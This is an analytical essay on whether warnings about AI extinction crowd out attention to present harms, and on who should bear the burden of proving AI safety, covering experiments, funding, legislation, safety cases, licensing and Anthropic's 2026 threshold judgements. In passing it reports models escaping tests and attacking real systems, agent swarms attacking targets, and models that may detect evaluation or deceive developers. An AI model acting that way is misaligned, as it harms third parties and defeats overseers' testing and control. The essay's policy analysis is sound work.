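Whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms is also a factual question about cause and effect, so people who say it does should offer some evidence, as should those who say that everyone can easily worry about both.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The best evidence is about public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

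Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's were about immediate harms, and a third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred.

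The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

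In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. It deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas in the second each rated only one statement of each kind, chosen at random. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke. Still, the article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that talking about the distant future doesn't automatically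 make people less alert to the problems AI causes now.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. The equal ratings are strange if people took the question literally, since the immediate harms were things like bias and job losses. This suggests that people use such scales to express a general level of unease, and that small differences in their ratings don't mean very much.

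A more serious limitation is that these ratings don't force anyone to choose. Participants can rate every risk highly, but newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi have shown that reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people care less about bias. But the distraction claim is usually about months of news dominated by the subject, and often about editors and officials, whom the experiments did not study.

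### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about different AI concerns. They wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A typical participant therefore saw each message about three times.

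Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth out of six themes.

With only three messages per theme, the ranking depends a good deal on how each message was worded. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The three messages about existential risk may also have been poor. But the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people are more concerned about immediate harms.

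Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, even around the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The clearest rise in interest in regulation thus came from a present harm, which suggests that extinction had not been crowding other AI topics out of the public mind. Search data are a crude measure, though, because people may worry about something without looking it up. In several polls, about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

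None of this tests whether one topic displaces another. A message can persuade hardly anyone and still get heavy news coverage, which is roughly what Lennard says is happening. The message test does show that warning about extinction is a poor way to win over the public, so a company that wanted to hold people's attention would do better to choose another subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because that could create public demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Some critics might see this as an attempt to take over their cause, but it is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, because concern about extinction leads people to campaign about present harms.

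Little direct evidence has appeared since the events of September 2026. A review published that month, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as the main evidence. It concludes that they count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Lennard writes that a consensus against AI's existing harms was growing across the political spectrum just as the executives spoke, and mentions mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. She offers this as a reason to be suspicious of their timing, but her account also implies that public concern about present harms had grown during three years of prominent warnings about extinction.

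### Money and researchers

Marcus is right that investment and warnings have grown together. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They offer a simpler explanation for this, which is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and alarmed other people.

Investors also fund companies whose leaders don't give such warnings, which helps separate the two explanations. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. One company is weak evidence, and warnings might still increase investment somewhat. But Marcus needs evidence that they increase it a lot, and he shows only that warnings and investment keep occurring together.

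Even if the warnings do enrich AI companies, they don't necessarily take money from work on present harms. An investor who puts $10 million into Anthropic probably wouldn't otherwise have given it to a charity that investigates biased hiring software. The harm would be indirect, because richer companies can build more data centres and hire more lobbyists. Marcus's complaint about concentrated power makes sense here. People who think the risk of extinction is real can share it, and they should be especially troubled if their warnings are helping to fund the technology they fear.

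Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who examined search trends, funding and policy and found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while attention to existential risk increased. The grants of the Ford Foundation, a large American funder, fit this finding, even though one would expect the two causes to compete directly for charitable funding. In August 2023 the foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its largest previous grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In the same month it gave $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021.

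This is weak evidence against the distraction claim. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so they may have settled some of these before the statement on extinction appeared. The figures also end in 2023, and we can't tell from them how much the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Marcus estimates that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and it would be surprising if none of that money could have gone to groups like Gebru's. How much depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. A donor who cares about AI might have funded research on discrimination, while one who cares about preventing deaths might have bought mosquito nets.

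The competition is clearer for researchers, because time spent testing whether a model deceives its developers can't be spent testing whether it discriminates against applicants. Few seem to have switched to existential risk, however, given that only 3 per cent of AI researchers named it as their greatest worry in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that the two concerns can favour different technical work. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data helps with present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce the danger from a superintelligence.

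### Legislators' time

The claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms is most plausible for parliaments, because they have a limited number of days in their calendars, but the evidence on parliaments is also the poorest.

Swoboda and colleagues cite politicians' decisions as evidence that concern about extinction has not crowded out attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after a year full of warnings about extinction, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it might hinder innovation and overlooked dangers from smaller models.

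The count of laws passed is decent evidence about which measures succeed, but it doesn't show how much time each measure took or how that time would otherwise have been used. Legislators, their staff and campaigners all worked on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Without it, they might have spent some of those hours on a stronger law on deepfakes, or on something unrelated to AI, such as a bill about water rights.

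International meetings provide some support for the critics. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help people whose problems never reach the agenda of any global meeting. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should come first when mostly wealthy countries say it should, a complaint that experiments on American and British readers can't resolve. The paper cites the damage that online misinformation had already done in Kenya before chatbots existed.

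Politicians have also acted on the distraction claim. The same article reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. According to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, by the Washington think tank Brookings, governments shifted their focus away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings thought this was good for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent, but it also wanted policymakers to understand the existential threat.

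That change of emphasis provides a rough test. If concern about existential risk had been crowding out present harms, they should have received more attention once it faded. That doesn't seem to have happened in the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues describe American policy in 2025 as favouring the industry and faster development over reducing risks of any kind. A new president had taken office, which makes the comparison less clear. But it suggests that the main rival to both causes may be the wish to win an economic race, and that a loss of attention to one does little to help the other.

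A better study would count the hours that legislative committees spent on each AI topic, and the staff and money that regulators assigned to it. It could also compare states that took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar states that did not. Until someone does such a study, nobody should be very confident about whether concern about extinction has displaced other regulation. The September warnings would be a good occasion for one, since they drew far more attention than anything in 2023.

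### Whether the companies mean to distract

In October 2026 Alexander replied to people who think the warnings are a corporate plot. He describes three suspected motives: companies might want to make their AI look powerful enough to be useful to businesses, to draw newspaper coverage away from plagiarism and water use, or to persuade the government to trust only a few large companies with AI and ban the rest. He says all three suspicions are "clearly false" and offers three arguments.

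His first point is that experts who don't work for the companies are just as concerned. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which most respondents were academics and concern was widespread. He also lists people who left the companies. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone trying to raise the value of their shares would not usually risk losing them.

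Alexander doesn't quite show that outsiders are *just as* concerned as company employees, because he has no comparable figure for employees, and a list of people who resigned in alarm leaves out those who resigned for other reasons. But his argument still works if many people with nothing to sell share the fear, since a corporate plot can't easily explain why they do.

He next argues that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while employed at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do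 we win?" If that is accurate, Brockman was the most interested in money of those present, yet he did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise it.

Gebru gives another example, though she draws a different conclusion from it. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI and not climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Musk said this to a sceptical researcher more than a decade before the warnings of September 2026.

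These histories are good evidence that the executives did not invent their fears to sell products, but weaker evidence about why they speak when they do. Someone can sincerely believe something for thirteen years and mention it more often when it becomes useful. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing. But other events that summer and September explain it at least as well. Models had escaped from tests during the summer, Coxon had resigned on the Tuesday, and Amodei published his essay on the Saturday.

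Finally, Alexander says that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues give a reason to agree when they argue that frightening politicians about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation. Companies with dangerous products have more often played the danger down, as tobacco and energy firms did. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the executives' warnings. This is evidence against a plan to push up share prices quickly, but weaker evidence against a plan to keep out competitors, which could be worth a temporary fall. Looking at which laws companies lobby for and against would help show whether they want to keep out competitors. Gebru's charge of regulatory capture becomes hard to maintain if they support rules that would cost them more than their rivals, but much more convincing if they support warnings in public and oppose every binding rule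 in private.

Some of Gebru's claims would be hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been increasing the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both could be true at different times. But if selling shares and not selling them are both taken to show that the warnings are self-serving, the companies' decision is not evidence for or against that claim.

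Alexander's reply also doesn't address most of the distraction claim. Lennard says she doesn't care what the executives believe, and Marcus accepts that some people at the companies are sincere. Both are concerned with the effects of the warnings, which sincerity doesn't change. Proof of a bad motive would not show that the warnings were false, either. When people have a financial interest in a warning, it makes sense to give their word less weight and ask people who have no such interest. Many people with no financial interest in AI are also worried about extinction.

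### A moving boundary

The whole argument assumes that one can tell present harms from distant ones, and that has become harder as AI has improved.

When Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments, the usual examples of present harm were biased decisions, misinformation, job losses and fake pornography. In September 2026, Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* included the use of AI in war and health care, and Lennard wrote of "AI war machines". The change is only partial, since Nature had already mentioned an arms race in military AI in 2023, calling the possible result "doomsday, perhaps", though not the kind that people worried about extinction usually discussed. But autonomous weapons used to appear mostly in arguments about the future, and critics can now cite military AI as a present harm.

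The attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents and by Mythos 5 are even harder to classify. Someone who cares only about present harms should object to both attacks, because the targets were real. Someone worried about extinction sees them as an early form of losing control. A rule that made companies watch their agents more closely would address both concerns.

Experts' concerns don't divide neatly into present harms and extinction risks either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 27 per cent of experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their top concerns, 24 per cent named the centralisation of power, and 22 per cent named disinformation. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied close behind. The top two concerns are already serious problems, and they are also among the main routes by which AI might disempower humanity.

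People worried about existential risk can answer the distraction claim by arguing that more capable AI would make present harms worse too, so anyone who cares about those harms has a reason to care how fast capability grows. Better AI would clearly worsen some of them, by helping a government to watch its citizens, a criminal to break into hospitals' computers and an army to choose targets with less human involvement. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction, and it seems that work to prevent extinction could also help with current problems.

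The reply works less well for harms caused by AI performing badly. Jacobin complains that AI is used in war and health care before it is ready because people have overstated what it can do, and that users who don't understand the technology accept its mistakes. Gebru likewise objects to faulty and unreliable systems. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, so progress could reduce this kind of harm, but it might not if people check a better system less often and trust it with more important decisions. For example, doctors may stop checking for errors if they see one in ten thousand cases rather than one in ten.

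Critics of AI companies have begun to disagree about this. On the day Lennard called talk of existential risk a distraction, *The Nation*, another left-leaning magazine, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Putting present harms first requires deciding when a harm counts as present. If a law takes three years to write and pass, legislators who began work on biased algorithms in 2023 and ignored everything that had not happened yet would have finished in 2026 with no law about AI agents that attack strangers' computers. Legislators can't prepare for every feared harm, since some never arrive, but if they wait for each one to happen, their laws will always be about earlier systems.

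## Whether danger or safety has to be proved first

Legislators who don't want to wait for each new harm can put the burden of proof on companies by making them show that a product is safe before they sell it. A company that can't satisfy the regulator may be unable to sell its product, which is a more serious consequence than a sceptic faces for failing to persuade Yoshua Bengio in a debate.

### Medicines and aircraft

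In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol, and it contained none. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe.

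A company could still start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection in time, normally within sixty days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. If Kelsey had needed to prove danger, she would have had to let the drug through. Since 1962, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval, even if the FDA raises no objection.

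American law treats dietary supplements the opposite way from drugs. A company can usually sell a supplement without proving it safe, and the FDA has to prove danger to remove it. In 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004. The rules for American AI developers are much closer to those for supplements than to those for drugs.

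The burden of proof on a drug company also grows in stages. The company needs fairly modest evidence, much of it from animals, to begin a small trial in people, and far more to sell the drug to millions. An equivalent rule for AI would require some evidence before a company trained or tested a powerful model and more before it released one. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered the models that attacked real systems during tests in summer 2026.

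Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator too. By the usual guideline, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If each of three independent systems fails about once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. On Boeing's 737 MAX, however, software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had formally met its burden of proof, but the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

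After the second crash, the American regulator at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China and several other countries had already grounded it. Once a product is in use, the burden of proof tends to move back to those who think it is dangerous.

### What developers would have to show

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI developers carry the burden of proving their systems safe. He notes that software makers usually have users click "Agree" on terms that disclaim all responsibility. He also thinks developers can't judge their own products impartially because their careers and shares depend on the answer. He compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

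Developers have the evidence because they control the model, the training records and the logs, much as a doctor knows better than the patient whether the guidelines were followed. This is a better reason to make developers supply the proof than their conflict of interest, which is a good reason to have someone else check it.

Yampolskiy's rule may amount to a ban on developing superintelligence. He writes that complex software may be impossible to make sufficiently safe, even in principle, and he concedes that nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. If he is right about both, no developer of superintelligence could ever meet the burden of proof.

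A safety case is a more achievable demand. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies with oil platforms in British waters have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A platform's safety case might claim that the crew could escape a fire, and support this with claims that the alarms work and that at least one escape route would stay clear. Each supporting claim would have its own test results, so a critic could challenge it separately.

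Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in 2024. They wrote that a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one. For much more powerful systems, they added that a developer could rely on the judgement of other AI that has earned trust. Capability gains undermine the argument from inability. The developers of an early chatbot could reasonably say that it was too weak to run a large cyberattack. Developers whose models find thousands of software flaws have to argue instead that safeguards would work or that the model can be trusted, and researchers are much worse at establishing either. Even if nobody has changed the rules, this may be the clearest way in which progress has made developers' burden of proof heavier.

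Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form as a safety case. It claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models actually received, and tests of their alignment. Two of the four claims are only that such a misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, as with the three aircraft systems, but only if they don't all fail together. For example, if earlier and current models could both tell when they were being tested, Anthropic could have been misled about both. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

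A safety case can also become a formality. An RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and an inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

### Permits and liability

Some critics who put present harms first ask for much the same thing. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed licences for high-risk AI, which would require a firm to show that a system was secure, accurate and not discriminatory before using it. They explicitly place the burden of proof on developers, though they are mainly concerned with unfair treatment rather than extinction. Gebru wants companies to be held responsible for faulty products under existing laws.

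In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Someone could support licensing for either reason without accepting Hubinger's estimate of the risk.

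A permit puts the burden of proof on the company before anyone is hurt, whereas under ordinary liability the victim has to prove afterwards that the company's product caused the harm, although a law can make this easier. The prospect of paying damages should make a company more careful about biased hiring software. Liability works less well for enormous losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. Amodei's example of a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would strain most companies, and after an extinction nobody could sue. People who worry mainly about extinction therefore need something like permits, while liability may be enough for many present harms.

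### The case for making regulators prove danger

Nobody can prove that a product is safe in general. The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, but people use a language model for almost anything and keep finding new uses. Testing can't solve this problem either. If a product works n times without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To show that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a disaster, under conditions that matched real use. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating an aircraft's failure rate from its parts, but nobody understands the parts of a language model well enough to do the same.

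This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, but a weaker one to demanding a safety case for a stated use, which can include restrictions on who may use the model and what it may connect to. If a developer can't say what a model is for or how people will use it, that is a reason for some caution.

Requiring strict proof also causes delay, and regulators may not notice the harm this does. An official who approves a drug that kills people can expect a public hearing, but nobody can identify the patients harmed when a good drug is held up. In 1988 AIDS activists drew attention to those patients by protesting at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later created a faster route for drugs against life-threatening diseases. AI safeguards can do similar harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's refusals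 in biology by about 85 per cent, because the model had been blocking too many harmless requests, but kept virology and toxicology off limits.

Large firms can meet a heavy burden of proof more easily than small ones because they can afford more lawyers and testers. The legal publication Lawfare notes that Amodei wants rules to exempt smaller companies that don't work on the most advanced models. This is sensible for now. But in a few years a small firm may be able to train models that only the largest firms can train today, so an exemption should depend on what a model can do as well as on the size of the company.

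### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that are ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence they may act too late, especially if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

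Faster progress makes governments more likely both to act too late and to regulate too early. They have less time between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But early rules also go out of date sooner. Lawfare criticizes many American bills for treating AI as a fixed technology, with definitions that may not fit the next models.

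The *International AI Safety Report* mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance what measures they will take if particular evidence appears, which saves time when it does. Or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, so that the developer, rather than the regulator, has to wait when evidence is lacking.

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about what "evidence-based" AI policy should mean. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues argued in *Science* that scientific evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more of it, for example by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can become an excuse for delay, as it did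 for the tobacco industry. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models, so a rule against acting without evidence would reward them for not looking for it. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted the first regulations to make developers produce and share information.

The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, since both wanted governments to find out more. The warning about delay still seems right, and a government that demands evidence before acting should at least require someone to collect it. According to Lawfare, Amodei adds that an honest search for evidence must also be able to find a lack of danger.

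### Who loses today if the evidence is inconclusive

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

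The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

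The companies' commitments under the accord are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". Suppose an auditor spends three months at one of the companies and still can't tell whether its controls would catch a deceptive model. The company has promised to fix the problems its auditors identify, but this auditor hasn't identified any, so the company can keep training and selling models while the public bears the risk.

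The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, linked to an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. While the framework was confidential, outsiders could not know what would happen after an inconclusive review. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is binding, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They don't have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

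The plan in Amodei's September essay would put more of the burden on developers. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A company that followed this rule would have to wait if the evaluators couldn't confirm it. The evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks, and would examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. The other two steps are for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Both are harder, because the agreement among companies may need legal help from governments, and agreements with authoritarian governments depend on checking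 whether other countries comply.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei then proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thus expects developers to show that each new advance is safe, but leaves it to doubters to show that AI development as a whole is not. These positions are consistent, just as a city can require a safety certificate for every new bridge without requiring proof that bridges are a good idea. But the arrangement works only if evaluators can withhold approval.

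### A judgement about biology

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after judging that it did not cross the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

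Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model to work on difficult research problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited research of little relevance or overestimated how new an idea was.

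Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody knows what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The first complaint is especially important, because a developer that decides what counts as a dangerous result only after seeing it has hardly accepted a burden of proof.

Anthropic had made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and released it despite that uncertainty about the higher threshold. The uncertainty did affect the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers the same model to everyone as Fable, with strong protections in biology, while researchers who want the less restricted Mythos have to apply. By default, the company may sell the model, but biologists are refused until they show a legitimate need.

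A judgement about AI research was closer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, given METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR's range includes values below and above a doubling. If the test is whether AI has doubled the pace, the estimate doesn't prove whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so the result depends on the default, which Anthropic chose. Anthropic's August risk report also lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and new biological weapons. There may be good reasons for those changes, but they show that Anthropic can revise the standards its own models have to meet, which a drug company can't do for its drugs.

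### A ladder of measures

How high the risk must be to justify an action depends on that action's cost and effect, though people often argue as if all actions cost the same. The comparison below applies the action threshold formula to five measures, assuming a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The measures' costs and effects are invented, and each measure is considered on its own.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the risk is above |
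|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Incident reporting | 0.05 | 2% | 0.25% |
| Outside audits | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Licensing | 5 | 25% | 2% |
| A pause of several years | 40 | 40% | 10% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should support research, reporting and audits, but oppose licensing and a pause. The danger sceptic, whose estimate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent because of capability gains, would have supported only research before and should now support reporting and audits too. The concerned person, whose estimate rose from 5 to 22.5 per cent, already favoured licensing and should now also favour a pause. The same progress gives both a reason to support more measures, though they still disagree about licensing and a pause.

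The measures also affect one another. If the first three together removed a fifth of the risk, licensing would have less left to remove, and its threshold would rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent. But reporting and audits also produce evidence, which might show that the risk is much higher or lower than people thought, so incident reporting could be worth more than its small direct effect suggests.

The figures for a pause are the most doubtful. If careful companies stopped and reckless ones did not, a pause might remove only 4 per cent of the risk instead of 40. Its threshold would then be 100 per cent, so no estimate of the danger could justify it. This is why Amodei can take the risk very seriously and still reject a pause. Someone who wants a pause has to show both that AI is dangerous and that enough developers and countries would comply.

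Licensing is the first step on the ladder at which a developer loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In this example, a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to justify that change, so someone can support it while thinking a catastrophe unlikely. If only the developers of the most capable models needed a licence, licensing might cost 1 unit instead of 5 and remove nearly as much of the danger. The threshold would then fall to about 0.4 per cent, and the danger sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.9 per cent, should support it.
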